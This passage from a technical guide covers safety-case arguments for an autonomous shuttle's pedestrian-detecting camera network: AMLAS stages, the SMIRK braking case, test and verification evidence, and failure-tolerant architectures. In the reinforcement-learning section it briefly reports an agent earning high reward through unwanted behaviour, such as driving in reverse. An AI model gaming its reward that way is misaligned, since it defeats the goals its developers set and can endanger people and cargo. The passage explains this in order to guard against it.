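Goals G2 and G6 of the shuttle's safety case both depend on the camera network, and UL 4600 leaves the developer to build the argument for them. The University of York's AMLAS method is one way to build it. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. The developer carries them out alongside the engineering and returns to an earlier stage whenever a later one reveals a problem.

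Each stage ends with an argument pattern, a GSN diagram whose text has blanks in curly brackets, as in "{ML component} satisfies its allocated system safety requirements". The developer fills in the blanks for its own project. Patterns save work and spread good practice, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it does not fit can be dangerous.

| Stage | Inputs | Activity | Artefacts produced | Main claim in the pattern |
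| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the environment, system and component | Decide which safety requirements the component must meet | Requirements allocated to the component | The component satisfies its allocated requirements in the defined environment |
| 2. Requirements | Allocated requirements | Turn them into performance and robustness requirements, and validate these | Machine-learning safety requirements; validation results | These requirements preserve the intent of the allocated ones, and the model satisfies them |
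| 3. Data | Machine-learning safety requirements | Specify, collect and check the data | Data requirements with a justification; three data sets; data log; validation results | The data are sufficient for developing and verifying the model |
| 4. Learning | Requirements; development and internal test data | Train candidate models and choose one | Model; development log; internal test results | The development of the model is sufficient |
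| 5. Verification | Requirements; model; verification data | Test the model independently, with formal proofs where possible | Verification results and log | The model satisfies each requirement |
| 6. Deployment | Model; system safety requirements; system and environment descriptions; operational scenarios | Integrate the model and test the system | Log of erroneous behaviour; integration test results | The allocated requirements still hold in the deployed system |

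The six patterns differ in how strongly they support the safety argument. The verification results directly support the claim that the model satisfies its requirements. The data and learning arguments attach to that claim at assurance claim points, so they only add confidence. If a reviewer finds a flaw in how the developer collected the training images, the claim may still be true, but the reviewer has less reason to rely on the test results.

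### From braking to data

Scoping starts from the requirement that the shuttle brakes for a pedestrian in its path. Engineers work out how much of this requirement the network has to meet, given the rest of the vehicle. A radar that detected pedestrians independently could justify a less strict requirement for the network, and so could a driver, although people tend to rely too much on automation. The shuttle has neither, so the network alone has to meet the limit of one failure in a million critical encounters.

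A common mistake in scoping is to start from a metric the machine-learning team already reports, such as average precision. Hawkins and colleagues want the allocated requirement to be independent of any learning technology, so that it expresses what the vehicle needs. The pattern also relies on the assumption that the vehicle's safety engineers identified the right requirements. The shuttle's developer has to support that assumption elsewhere in the case, under G4.

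In the second stage, engineers translate the result into two kinds of requirement on the model. Performance requirements set measurable results, and robustness requirements set the range of conditions in which the model must achieve them. The third stage turns both into requirements on the data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For the shuttle, the whole translation might look like this:

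| Level | Requirement |
| --- | --- |
| System | The shuttle brakes for a pedestrian in its path |
| Network | In at most one in a million critical encounters, the network fails to detect the pedestrian in time |
| Performance | The network reports the pedestrian by the last frame that leaves enough time to brake, and unnecessary stops stay below a set rate per hour |
| Robustness | Performance holds in all the light and weather described in C1, and for people who stand, kneel, use a wheelchair or are partly hidden |
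| Relevant data | The images come from cameras like the shuttle's, mounted at the same height, in similar streets |
| Complete data | The images cover the combinations of light, weather, posture and concealment in the robustness requirement |
| Accurate data | Every pedestrian has a correct label, including people in dark doorways |
| Balanced data | Every relevant group, including wheelchair users, appears often enough for the network to learn to detect it |

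The performance requirement counts encounters instead of frames because, as with BSI's stop signs, the danger depends on how the misses cluster. Engineers can validate the requirements by expert review or by simulating a system that meets them. For the shuttle, they could simulate a detector that only just meets the requirements and concentrates its misses in the worst permitted places. If the simulated shuttle hits pedestrians too often, the team learns before training a network that the requirements are too weak.

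A typical mistake at the requirements stage is to rely on one overall score. Hawkins and colleagues point out that misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 matters less than misreading it as 70, although both errors lower a classifier's accuracy by the same amount.

Data can have flaws that a count of images does not reveal. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal scans in which three specialists labelled the images by majority vote. When the same specialists settled their disagreements by discussion instead, the same model's errors fell by 30%. They also describe a model for predicting acute kidney failure, where 93.6% of the training data came from men. A typical mistake is to call data balanced because each class has the same number of examples. The shuttle's developer could have as many images with pedestrians as without, but almost none that show wheelchair users.

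The link from safety to data is the weakest part of this translation. The claim in the data pattern is only that the data requirements make it possible to develop a satisfactory model. Paterson and colleagues list how to justify the four data properties from a safety perspective as an open question. The shuttle's developer can require more images of wheelchair users, but it cannot calculate how many it needs to reach 10⁻⁶.

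### Training, verifying and deploying the model

Developers train candidate models on the development data and compare them on the internal test data. They never see the verification data. In the learning stage, a typical mistake is to let the internal test images influence the training. Even if the developers avoid this, comparing many candidates on the same images favours one that scores well partly by chance, so the chosen model's score is probably too high.

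The development log records why the team chose a type of model, its settings and its detection threshold. This record matters because a failed test gives little indication of how to change a neural network. If the model fails more often on images in bright sunlight, for example, the team may need to return to the data stage and collect more such images.

As in BSI's use case, an independent team then verifies the model with realistic but hard images. Hawkins and colleagues want this team to keep details of the images the model fails on secret from the developers, who might otherwise add those images to the training set. The next network could then pass on them and still fail on similar ones.

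The verification set was chosen to contain more difficult cases than the route does, so its failure rate does not estimate the shuttle's failure rate in service. The developer needs a separate, representative sample to support the 10⁻⁶ in G2. A formal proof that the output stays the same if each pixel changes by less than 0.06 is little evidence of how the network performs in rain.

A verified model may behave differently on the vehicle, and assuming otherwise is a typical mistake in deployment. The vehicle's computer may need a smaller version of the model, with parameters stored in fewer digits, which can reduce performance. Paterson and colleagues therefore rerun the verification on the target hardware in their stop-sign example.

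Paterson and colleagues also change the deployment stage. In the 2021 guidance, Hawkins and colleagues have the developer predict the model's wrong outputs, log them and design the system's response. Paterson and colleagues replace that log with a record of deployment assumptions about the hardware, sensors, software libraries and inputs the model will receive. Both logs are labelled "DD", so a safety case that cites AMLAS artefacts by letter should name the version.

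Deployment can also expose gaps in the first stage. Paterson and colleagues describe a decision-support system for prostate cancer that could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. Nobody had identified this hazardous condition during design, so the team had to re-evaluate its hazard analysis.

### SMIRK, a complete published case

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied all six AMLAS stages to SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that brakes for pedestrians, and published the software, the data and the safety case. They believe this was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people other than its authors. SMIRK assists a human driver and runs only in a simulator.

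The operational design domain is deliberately small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural single-lane road with clear markings, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. The sensors are always clean. Even so, the safety case needs all 34 artefacts that AMLAS prescribes.

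SMIRK acts when its radar finds an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds. A neural network then looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image. If it finds one, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a set of rules rejects impossible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. SMIRK brakes at full force only if the detection passes both checks.

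The hazard analysis found two dangers. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could be fatal, but the driver can still brake. It might also brake for a "ghost", an object that is not a pedestrian, and the driver can do nothing about that. For objects within the four-second limit, the team set these performance requirements:

| Property | Requirement |
| --- | --- |
| Accuracy within 80 m | 93% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% |
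| False positives within 80 m | At most 0.1% per image |
| Five consecutive frames, pedestrian within 80 m | At most one miss in 99% of such sequences |
| Position of a pedestrian within 80 m | Within 50 cm of the true position |
| Speed | At least 10 frames a second |

The 93% figure began as an example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues validated it in a feasibility analysis and in system tests. These can show that SMIRK achieves 93%, but not that 93% is safe enough. The shuttle's developer could not reuse the figure, because the shuttle's limit comes from a collision budget.

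The requirement on sequences is more informative than the one on single frames. If misses were independent, a network that missed 7% of frames would pass only about 96% of the five-frame sequences. To pass 99%, it could miss no more than about 3.3% of frames. But the requirement also allows a complete failure in one sequence out of 100, which may be defensible with a driver at the wheel but would be much too lax for the shuttle.

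The robustness requirements cover people of all sizes and appearances in any upright pose, but exclude people who sit or lie on the road. Two of the four requirements, those on size and appearance, emerged only when reviewers from several organisations formally inspected the specification. This supports AMLAS's decision to make validation a separate activity.

### SMIRK's data and anomaly detector

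The team generated all its images in the simulator. Eight human figures each appear in 616 scenarios with different speeds, angles and distances, for a total of 4,928. Another 100 scenarios show simple shapes such as cones and spheres, which SMIRK must not brake for. Scripts produced exact labels, which avoids the usual errors of human labellers.

The training data contain three of the eight figures, all adults. The only child and the only construction worker appear in the verification data. Borg and colleagues separated the figures on purpose, because the simulated images vary so little that sharing figures between the sets would have made the tests too easy. The split is a fair test of whether the network generalises, but it means the data meet the requirement to represent every type of pedestrian only if all three sets are counted together.

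The second network, the anomaly detector, is an autoencoder, which compresses each image to 1,024 numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original. It learned to do this on the training images, so it reconstructs similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the mean squared difference between the original and the reconstruction exceeds 0.004, SMIRK treats the object as an anomaly and does not brake for it, whatever later frames show. The team switched the detector off for objects closer than 10 metres because its results there were highly unreliable.

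This design reduces ghost braking but misses more pedestrians. In SMIRK's limited operating domain, the unfamiliar object is a cone, but on the shuttle's route it could be a wheelchair user who looks unlike anyone in the training set. A detector built this way would stop the shuttle from braking for her even if the first network had found her. The shuttle's developer would have to treat an unfamiliar object as a reason for caution instead.

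### What SMIRK's tests can show

A company that had no part in developing the model led the verification. It measured performance on the full verification set and on eight subsets, including distant pedestrians, runners, children and women. A detection counts as correct if the overlap between the predicted box and the true box covers at least half of their combined area. In two of the paper's examples, the network detects the pedestrian, but the overlap is only 0.3 or 0.4, so the detection counts as a false positive. Braking would have been right in both cases if the pedestrian was in the car's path. A model's error count can therefore differ from the number of dangerous events.

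The complete system was also tested in 38 simulated scenarios, once as designed and once with random changes of up to 10%. The 25 scenarios with pedestrians were chosen from 2,430 possible combinations so that every pair of conditions occurs at least once. They could miss a failure that occurs only when three particular conditions combine. Four of the 25 also use a pedestrian figure from the training data, which makes them easier than the independent model tests.

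Borg and colleagues consider their evidence sufficient for the machine learning in SMIRK, but insist that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. The simulator has only one child and a few adults, so the tests cannot show how often SMIRK would miss real people. They see the negative examples as the greatest weakness. These are a few plain shapes, which poorly represent the bins, posters and animals that might cause ghost braking on a real road.

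The team also learned that choosing a model involves a safety decision. The formula that ranks candidate networks determines how many missed pedestrians the team will accept to avoid one false alarm, so the whole team has to agree on it. The detection threshold involves a similar choice, and the team set it at 0.448 because this kept false positives at 0.1% per image on 27,843 validation images.

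### Arguments organised by hazard

AMLAS follows the order of development, but an argument can support the same claim in other ways. Borg and colleagues mention a pattern that Wozniak and colleagues at the German research institute fortiss published in 2020. The pattern also uses pedestrian detection as its example and is part of a broader approach to generating safety cases. Schwalbe and colleagues (2020) instead break down the safety requirements to argue that the risk from functional insufficiencies is low enough.

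Another option is to organise the argument by how the learned component contributes to hazards. According to Paterson and colleagues, a template by Dong and colleagues starts with a structured search for ways the system could deviate from its intended behaviour. Fault trees then give probabilities for the learned component's failures. For the shuttle, the fault tree for a collision might have separate branches for a pedestrian the network never detects, one it detects too late and one it places on the pavement instead of the road. Each branch would receive a share of the 10⁻⁶ and its own evidence.

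A reader of a hazard-based argument can see at once what protects a pedestrian against each failure. In an AMLAS argument, the reader would have to look through the requirements, the data and the tests to find how low sun is handled. AMLAS is better at exposing a common cause, such as a gap in the training data that could affect all three branches of the hazard-based argument. The hazard-based argument also has no branch for a failure that nobody thought of.

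Paterson and colleagues criticise Dong's template, and two others, for not explaining how to connect development work to the argument. They developed AMLAS, so they have an interest in the comparison, but the criticism matters to a team that has to decide what to do next. The two structures combine well. A published AMLAS case for a wildfire alert system centres on two hazards, missing a real fire and reporting a false one, and explains how each stage controls them.

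### Reinforcement learning without a fixed data set

AMLAS mainly addresses models that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward. From this it learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions that earn a high total reward. The agent's actions affect which situations it encounters, so nobody can collect the complete training data in advance.

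*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method as AMLAS-RL, which keeps the six stages but replaces the three data sets with three plans. The training plan covers the choice of simulator, how each run starts and ends, and what to record. The internal test plan describes how the developers will judge the result, and an independent team writes a verification plan that the developers cannot see.

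The four data properties now apply mostly to the simulator and how the agent uses it. An accurate simulator reproduces real physics, a relevant one gives the agent the same kind of sensor readings it would get from the real vehicle, and a complete one covers the operating environment. For balance, the training plan must encourage the agent to explore new situations and revisit old ones where appropriate.

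The development log must include the reward function, because an agent can earn a high reward through behaviour that nobody wanted. For instance, a delivery vehicle might learn to drive everywhere in reverse, which could endanger its cargo. Evaluators therefore have to measure safety directly instead of relying on the reward.

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method with a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and limiting its time in unsafe zones:

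| Measure | Requirement | Internal test, 1,000 runs | General verification, 500 runs | Starting near the obstacle, 250 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaches the goal with energy left | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Time in unsafe zones | At most 20 steps | 15.94 on average | 15.51 on average | 23.48 on average |
| Hits the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle appears to pass the general tests but misses two requirements when it starts near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise going back to the data stage. The example makes a good case for independent, targeted tests. However, the general results are less reassuring than they look, because the limit of 20 steps applies to every run, and many runs could exceed it even with an average of 15.5. A vehicle with a true success rate of 59% would also score 60.2% or better in more than one test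 out of five.

The formulas in the paper contain two errors that a reviewer of a real safety case would need to catch. As printed, the reward function adds 10 points for a collision instead of subtracting them. The formal property for reaching the goal uses the code for a collision, so proving it as printed would show that the vehicle crashes at least 60% of the time. The results suggest that the actual software was correct.

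The boundary between the data and learning stages also becomes less clear. Developers write the reward function in the learning stage, but it influences which situations the agent explores, and therefore how complete and balanced its experience is. Imrie and colleagues plan to study this overlap and to repeat the example with a physical robot. Until there is better guidance, a developer who changes the reward should recheck which situations the agent encountered in training.

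## Choosing test evidence and knowing what it supports

Average accuracy, the share of images a network gets right, is the usual measure of a network but a weak measure of the shuttle's safety. A critical encounter occurs about once in 360,000 frames. If the ten frames before the shuttle must brake are the ones that matter, a network that gets all ten wrong and every other frame right is still 99.997% accurate. Goal G2 limits failures to one in a million encounters, so the developer needs evidence about encounters.

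### From frames to encounters

Leaving out the empty frames helps, but not enough. Suppose the network misses the pedestrian in 5% of the frames from critical encounters, and ten misses in a row leave the shuttle too little time to brake. If the misses were independent, the calculation for BSI's stop signs would apply, and the network would fail in about 10⁻¹³ of encounters, a ten-millionth of the limit.

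But the ten frames are a tenth of a second apart and show the same person in the same clothes against the same background. Suppose one pedestrian in 1,000 looks so unlike the training data that the network misses her in every frame. The failure rate is then at least 10⁻³, or 1,000 times the budget, and the shuttle hits somebody about once in 10,000 operating hours. These pedestrians barely change the average miss rate per frame, because they account for only 0.1 of its 5 percentage points.

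| How the misses fall | Frames missed overall | Failures per encounter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independently, at the same rate for everyone | 5% | 10⁻¹³ |
| One pedestrian in 1,000 missed in half of her frames, independently | 5% | 10⁻⁶ |
| One pedestrian in 1,000 missed in every frame | 5% | 10⁻³ |

The case in the middle row is easy to overlook. The unusual pedestrian alone uses up almost the whole budget, but an engineer watching the video would see the network detect her again and again.

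Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, shows how to derive a frame-level requirement from a safety objective. His example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. Aviation guidance allows a failure of minor severity once in 1,000 flight hours. A fault tree divides this among the parts of the system, and the sign detector may fail in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations. The detector examines 12 images and confirms a sign if it finds one in at least six of them, so it fails if it misses seven or more. If *p* is the probability of a miss in one image and misses are independent, the failure probability is:

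*P* = Σ C(12, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ᵏ, for *k* = 7 to 12

Here C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 12 images are misses. The result reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when *p* is about 0.124. Pai leaves a margin and requires *p* to be at most 0.1, so the detector must find the sign in at least 90% of images. This is looser than the 95% in BSI's stop-sign example, but a reader can trace where it comes from.

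Pai accepts that successive images are not independent, but argues that engineers may still use the formula to set requirements, as long as they don't use it to verify that the detector meets them. As with BSI's faded signs, a detector could meet the 90% requirement yet miss one sign in ten in every image, which is 500 times as many missed signs as the objective allows. The per-image figure is therefore a design target for the machine-learning team, and the safety case needs tests on real image sequences. Pai also leaves out false alarms, which he says makes the requirements too optimistic. The pilot remains the main safeguard in his example, whereas the shuttle has no driver and its limit is 200 times as strict.

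### How an insufficiency becomes a failure

Knowing how failures arise helps in deciding what other evidence is needed. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, traces the ISO 21448 chain of insufficiency, triggering condition and wrong output back to its causes, such as limitations in the training data or the model's architecture. In Burton's causal model, a wrong output becomes a safety-related failure only if later processing, such as a plausibility check, doesn't compensate for it.

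The shuttle's training data might contain too few umbrellas, so the network comes to rely on detecting a head. On a rainy day it misses a woman under an umbrella. The shuttle may still brake if the software that follows pedestrians from frame to frame was already tracking her, but otherwise it keeps moving.

Each link calls for its own evidence. The developer can measure how often the whole chain ends in failure, study the model's insufficiencies, and check whether the measures taken during design and operation work. Direct measurement looks sufficient, but Burton explains why it usually isn't. In his formal definition, a system is acceptably safe if

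Σ *P*(*i*) over inputs that satisfy *A* and *G* ÷ Σ *P*(*i*) over inputs that satisfy *A* ≥ *AC*

where *P*(*i*) is the probability of meeting input *i* in service, *A* stands for the assumptions about the operating conditions, *G* for the guarantees that the system must fulfil, and *AC* for the acceptance criterion. Nobody knows *P*(*i*) for a city street. A tester therefore counts failures in a sample and gives every input the same weight.

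For example, before the developer retrained the network, low sun caused 2 × 10⁻⁵ failures per critical encounter. A test set filmed only at midday would have given an estimate of zero, while one with low sun in half its encounters would have given about 5 × 10⁻⁴, 25 times too high.

The developer can choose from at least eight kinds of evidence for G2:

| Evidence | Claim it can support | What it assumes |
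| --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out test set | The network fails at about this rate in encounters like those in the set | The set resembles the route, and nobody trained on it |
| Results by group and condition | No listed group faces a much higher failure rate | Somebody listed the right groups and found enough people in each |
| Robustness test | The network tolerates a given change up to a given strength | The change resembles something that happens to real images |
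| Formal verification | No input in a defined range produces a wrong output | The range matters for safety, and the verifier has no bugs |
| Neuron coverage | The tests have activated most of the network | Activating a neuron reveals the faults connected with it |
| Scenario coverage | The tests include every listed combination of conditions | The list is complete |
| Explanations of outputs | The network bases its detections on the pedestrian | The explanation matches what the network computes |
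| Simulation | The shuttle behaves safely in scenarios too rare or dangerous to stage | The network reacts to simulated images as it does to real ones |

### Test sets and results by group

A held-out test set supports claims about the source it came from and little else. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), uses traffic-sign networks by Eraşcu and Postovan as a benchmark. One of these networks classified 96.45% of German test images correctly, but only 88.17% of Belgian signs and 81.50% of Chinese signs of the same classes. Its error rate on Chinese signs was about five times its rate on German ones, which could not have been predicted from the German result alone. The shuttle's developer has an easier task because the route is fixed, but should still expect lower accuracy on that route if the test images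 come from another city or only from summer.

Results by group reveal problems that the overall rate hides, such as a high miss rate for wheelchair users. Burton suggests making the distribution of errors part of the requirement, for example with a cap on successive misses or a rule that errors fall evenly across classes of input. However, a developer can only break results down by attributes that somebody has labelled, and the pedestrians the network persistently misses may share no labelled attribute. The network may also perform well on wheelchair users overall and at dusk overall, but still miss wheelchair users at dusk.

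The developer can look for such people without knowing what they look like, by recording the longest run of misses in each encounter. If each frame had an independent 5% chance of a miss, a run of five or more within ten frames would occur in about two encounters per million, so a test set of 10,000 encounters would have only about a 2% chance of containing one. If several turn up, the misses are not independent, and an engineer should look at each of those pedestrians. The absence of long runs is weaker evidence, because the test set may not include the kinds of pedestrian who would produce them.

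### Robustness tests

In a robustness test, engineers alter an image and check whether the output is still correct. They may add haze or noise in steps, as in BSI's use case, or search for the change that causes the largest error. A common search method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly nudges every pixel in the direction that increases the network's error while keeping the total change within a limit.

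Both kinds of test can mislead. Artificial haze may not affect the network as real fog does, and the most damaging pattern of pixels may never occur on a road. Even when a search finds no errors, some may still exist. One benchmark in the competition contains problems with planted errors that Ladner and colleagues describe as difficult for such searches to discover.

### How far formal verification scales

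Formal verification uses a proof instead of a search. The verifier starts with a range for each input, such as a pixel brightness between 0.40 and 0.42, and calculates the range of values that each layer of the network can produce. If the lowest possible score for "pedestrian" is above the detection threshold, no image within these ranges can make the network miss the pedestrian.

The calculated ranges are usually wider than the true ones. For example, if *a* lies between 0 and 1, a simple calculation puts *a* − *a* between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. When the ranges are too wide to settle the question, the verifier splits the problem into cases, such as a particular neuron being on or off, and tries again on each one. The number of cases can grow exponentially, so the verifier often runs out of time on large problems.

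The best tool on the 2026 competition's main track, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems within the time limits, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. But the competitors voted on which benchmarks to include, and the problems are small by the standards of a road vehicle. The object detector among them is a cut-down version of YOLOv2 that takes images of 52 × 52 pixels, while a high-definition frame has about 770 times as many pixels. The largest image classifier has 138 million parameters, but it appears in only 18 problems, some of which alter a single pixel.

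The narrow range of inputs that each proof covers is a bigger limitation than the size of the network. A verifier can prove properties that matter directly for safety in one aircraft collision-avoidance system, because the system's networks have only five inputs, all describing the state of the aircraft. For a camera network, the proof normally covers tiny changes to one image. One benchmark with realistic camera movements moves the camera by about a hundredth of a millimetre, whereas the shuttle at walking pace moves more than 10,000 times as far between two frames.

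Proofs also become scarce quickly, even for networks trained to make them easier. Ladner and colleagues report results for two classifiers of small photographs, with each colour value allowed to change by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255:

| Network | Correct on the original image | Proved correct for all allowed changes | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
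| Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

The wide network looks less robust, but the verifier left more than twice as many of its images undecided, so it may actually be more robust. A developer who compares networks by proved accuracy should also report the undecided cases.

Verifiers also make mistakes. In 2026, α,β-CROWN gave one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample, NeuralSAT gave 94, and a new tool called Agate gave 955. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so a false proof goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

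Because of rounding, a counterexample can cause an error on one computer but not on another, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) found in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Accepting violations within a tolerance of one millionth raised the number of wrong results from the tool CORA from 2 to 20. A proof about the network on the developer's computer therefore doesn't automatically apply to the compressed copy on the shuttle.

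Formal verification is worth using on the shuttle for networks with only a few physical quantities as inputs, such as a small network that sets braking force from speed and distance. For the camera network, it can support a narrow claim about how the network handles changes in noise or brightness in chosen images. It can't show that the network will detect a pedestrian in an image the proof didn't cover.

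### Coverage and explanations

Coverage measures are more useful for finding gaps than for showing that there are none. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that the tests activate, so a low figure shows that the tests never activated part of the network. A high figure is easy to get and means little, because faults can depend on combinations of neurons. Even in a collision-avoidance network with only 300 neurons, a handful of inputs might activate every neuron once, but there are 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) conceivable on/off patterns.

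Scenario coverage gives reviewers a list of tests they can understand. If the list has no entry for a child in rain, somebody can film that scene. But a single pass in each entry is very weak evidence of a low failure rate. Before retraining, the shuttle's network failed in one low-sun crossing out of 1,000, so a single low-sun test would have had a 99.9% chance of passing.

Explanations of a network's outputs are often heat maps, which mark the pixels that most affected a detection. Suppose the shuttle's heat maps highlight the stripes of a zebra crossing instead of the person. The network has probably learned to associate people with crossings, so the developer should test it with people who step out between parked cars. Explanations are most useful in a safety case when, as here, they point to a specific insufficiency and lead to a new test.

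Heat maps are much less reliable as reassurance. Methods for computing them have to simplify a calculation with millions of parameters, and two methods may mark different pixels in the same image. A sensible map for a pedestrian the network detected also doesn't show what happens when it misses one.

### Simulation

A simulator lets the developer run thousands of encounters that would be too dangerous to stage, and repeat each one with a single detail changed. It is well suited to questions about the parts of the vehicle other than the network, such as whether the shuttle stops in time if the network first detects the pedestrian at 15 metres. Answering that question requires accurate models of the brakes and road surface, both of which engineers can measure.

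Claims about the camera network need more evidence, because the simulated images must cause the same misses as real ones. An image can look convincing to a person and still lack the sensor noise or glare that confuses the network, or contain rendering artefacts that make a pedestrian easier to find. The developer should therefore repeat a set of track tests in the simulator and compare the results crossing by crossing. Suppose the network fails in 10 of 1,000 crossings on the track and in 10 of the same 1,000 in simulation, but only one crossing is on both lists. The simulator has then matched the failure rate by luck and can't predict which crossings the network will fail. Even a good match supports claims only about the kinds of crossing compared.

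Some researchers combine simulation with formal proof. In a benchmark described by Kaulen and colleagues, one network generates a camera image of a vehicle at a given distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the two as a single network with five inputs: the distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings. It can then cover a whole range of distances instead of tiny changes to one image. But the proof applies only to images that the first network can generate, which are no larger than 64 × 64 pixels. Somebody still has to argue that a real camera would produce similar images.

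### Combining numbers and judgement

No item in the table of evidence establishes G2 alone, so the developer must argue from several. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), Burton and Herd examine what can remain uncertain in such an argument. They distinguish uncertainty in the environment, in the observations of it and in the technical system, and use a hierarchy by Dow to separate uncertainty that statistics can handle from uncertainty that they can't. Applied to the shuttle's 5% miss rate, the hierarchy leads to these questions:

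| Level | What is uncertain | Question for the shuttle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Chance variation in the world | How much do misses vary from one encounter to the next? |
| 2 | The estimate from a sample | How wide is the confidence interval around 5%? |
| 3 | Whether the evidence is complete and valid | Do the test encounters include the people who use the route? |
| 4 | The structure that produces the numbers | Are successive misses independent, and what kinds of pedestrian has nobody considered? |

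More test frames narrow the interval at level 2 but may not help at levels 3 and 4. The gap between 10⁻¹³ and 10⁻³ failures per encounter comes from a mistaken assumption at level 4. According to Burton and Herd, reliable quantitative statements are no longer possible at that level, and the developer has to rely largely on qualitative judgement. For the shuttle, the developer needs reasons to believe that the route survey was thorough, that engineers looked for causes behind the long runs of misses, and that the data include people unlike those the team first imagined.

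Qualitative reasons are not enough either. A developer with diverse data, careful labelling and sensible heat maps may have a network that fails once in 1,000 encounters or once in a million, and only measurement can help to tell which. Burton and Herd conclude that a robust argument needs both qualitative reasoning and quantitative evidence, and that the developer must keep refining the argument after deployment.

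They acknowledge that it is not always clear what level of residual risk a mixed argument has established, and that the answer often depends on expert judgement. A developer who writes "10⁻⁶" at the top of such an argument can make a judgement look like a measurement. The shuttle's safety case should therefore state what failure rate the tests alone support, and which assumptions are needed to get from that rate to one in a million.

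## Limiting how much safety depends on the learned component

Suppose the shuttle's tests support a failure rate no lower than 10⁻³ per critical encounter, which is 1,000 times the limit in G2. The developer can keep improving the network, or design the rest of the shuttle so that a miss by the network rarely leads to a collision. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, adopted unchanged in India as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), favors a failure-tolerant architecture over improving the AI alone. If the developer takes that approach, the 10⁻⁶ limit applies to the whole detection system, and the developer has to reword G2 to match.

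| Architecture | Argument it allows | Main condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional safety function | The shuttle brakes even if the network misses the pedestrian | The function works without the network and covers the same hazard |
| Monitor | The shuttle slows down or stops when the network is unreliable | The monitor catches the misses in time |
| Redundant channels | A collision requires every channel to miss the same pedestrian | The channels rarely fail together |
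| Fallback to a safe stop | The shuttle reaches a safe state after a failure | Something detects the failure, and the stop is itself safe |

### A conventional function that overrides the network

Engineers can specify and verify a conventional safety function in the usual way. On the shuttle, it could be a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) and a program that brakes for any object in the path, whatever the object looks like. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on a design of this kind called Perception Simplex. Its detector is guaranteed to find an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

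*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With invented values of *k* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.2 metres, the guarantee covers a child one metre tall up to 40 metres away, but a person lying on the road, 0.3 metres high, only up to 5 metres away. The shuttle has to be able to stop within the guaranteed distance, so the formula also limits its speed.

This part of the argument needs no training data, but it assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still or move away. Bansal and colleagues leave crossing traffic as an open problem, so the shuttle's developer could use the guarantee for someone standing in the lane but not for someone stepping off the kerb.

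Perception Simplex also brakes too often, because it treats everything in the lidar's view as an obstacle in the vehicle's lane. Bansal and colleagues therefore let the safety function use lane boundaries from the learned driving model. The safety function then brakes for an obstacle in the vehicle's own lane, releases the throttle for one in the next lane and ignores the rest.

Each design was tested in ten simulation runs. The driving model alone hit an undetected obstacle in its lane every time. Both safety designs prevented every collision, but every run ended in a full stop. With the obstacle in a neighbouring lane, an example run shows Perception Simplex stalling and the new version finishing the route. The tests simulated missed detections by replaying driving commands recorded on an empty road, so they show how the designs respond to a miss but not how often one occurs.

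Bansal and colleagues let the safety function use a learned output only if it neither feeds into the learned obstacle detector nor depends on it. Both may still use the same camera image. On the shuttle, glare could hide a pedestrian from the detector and also shift the detected lane boundaries. The lidar would find her, but the safety function might place her in the next lane and only release the throttle, whereas Perception Simplex would brake. Bansal and colleagues exclude such double faults from the guarantees of both designs and accept a small loss of robustness in return for fewer stops. The loss could be large on the shuttle, where low sun affects the whole image.

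### End-to-end driving models

The driving model in these tests, TransFuser++, uses end-to-end learning, from sensor data to control commands. Bansal and colleagues also wanted the safety function to pass the obstacle's location to the driving model, so that it could plan a path around it. TransFuser++ can't accept such a constraint, so they tested the idea separately with a planner that can, and a significant fraction of those runs finished the route. With an end-to-end model like TransFuser++, the safety function can only override the commands, which usually means braking.

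The developer also loses evidence, because G2 depends on engineers counting detections and an end-to-end model doesn't have to output any. TransFuser++ does output detections and lane boundaries that a monitor can use, but a correct detection of a pedestrian doesn't show that the planned path takes the pedestrian into account. The monitor therefore has to check the path or the brake command itself, and the safety case has to rely more on tests of the complete vehicle.

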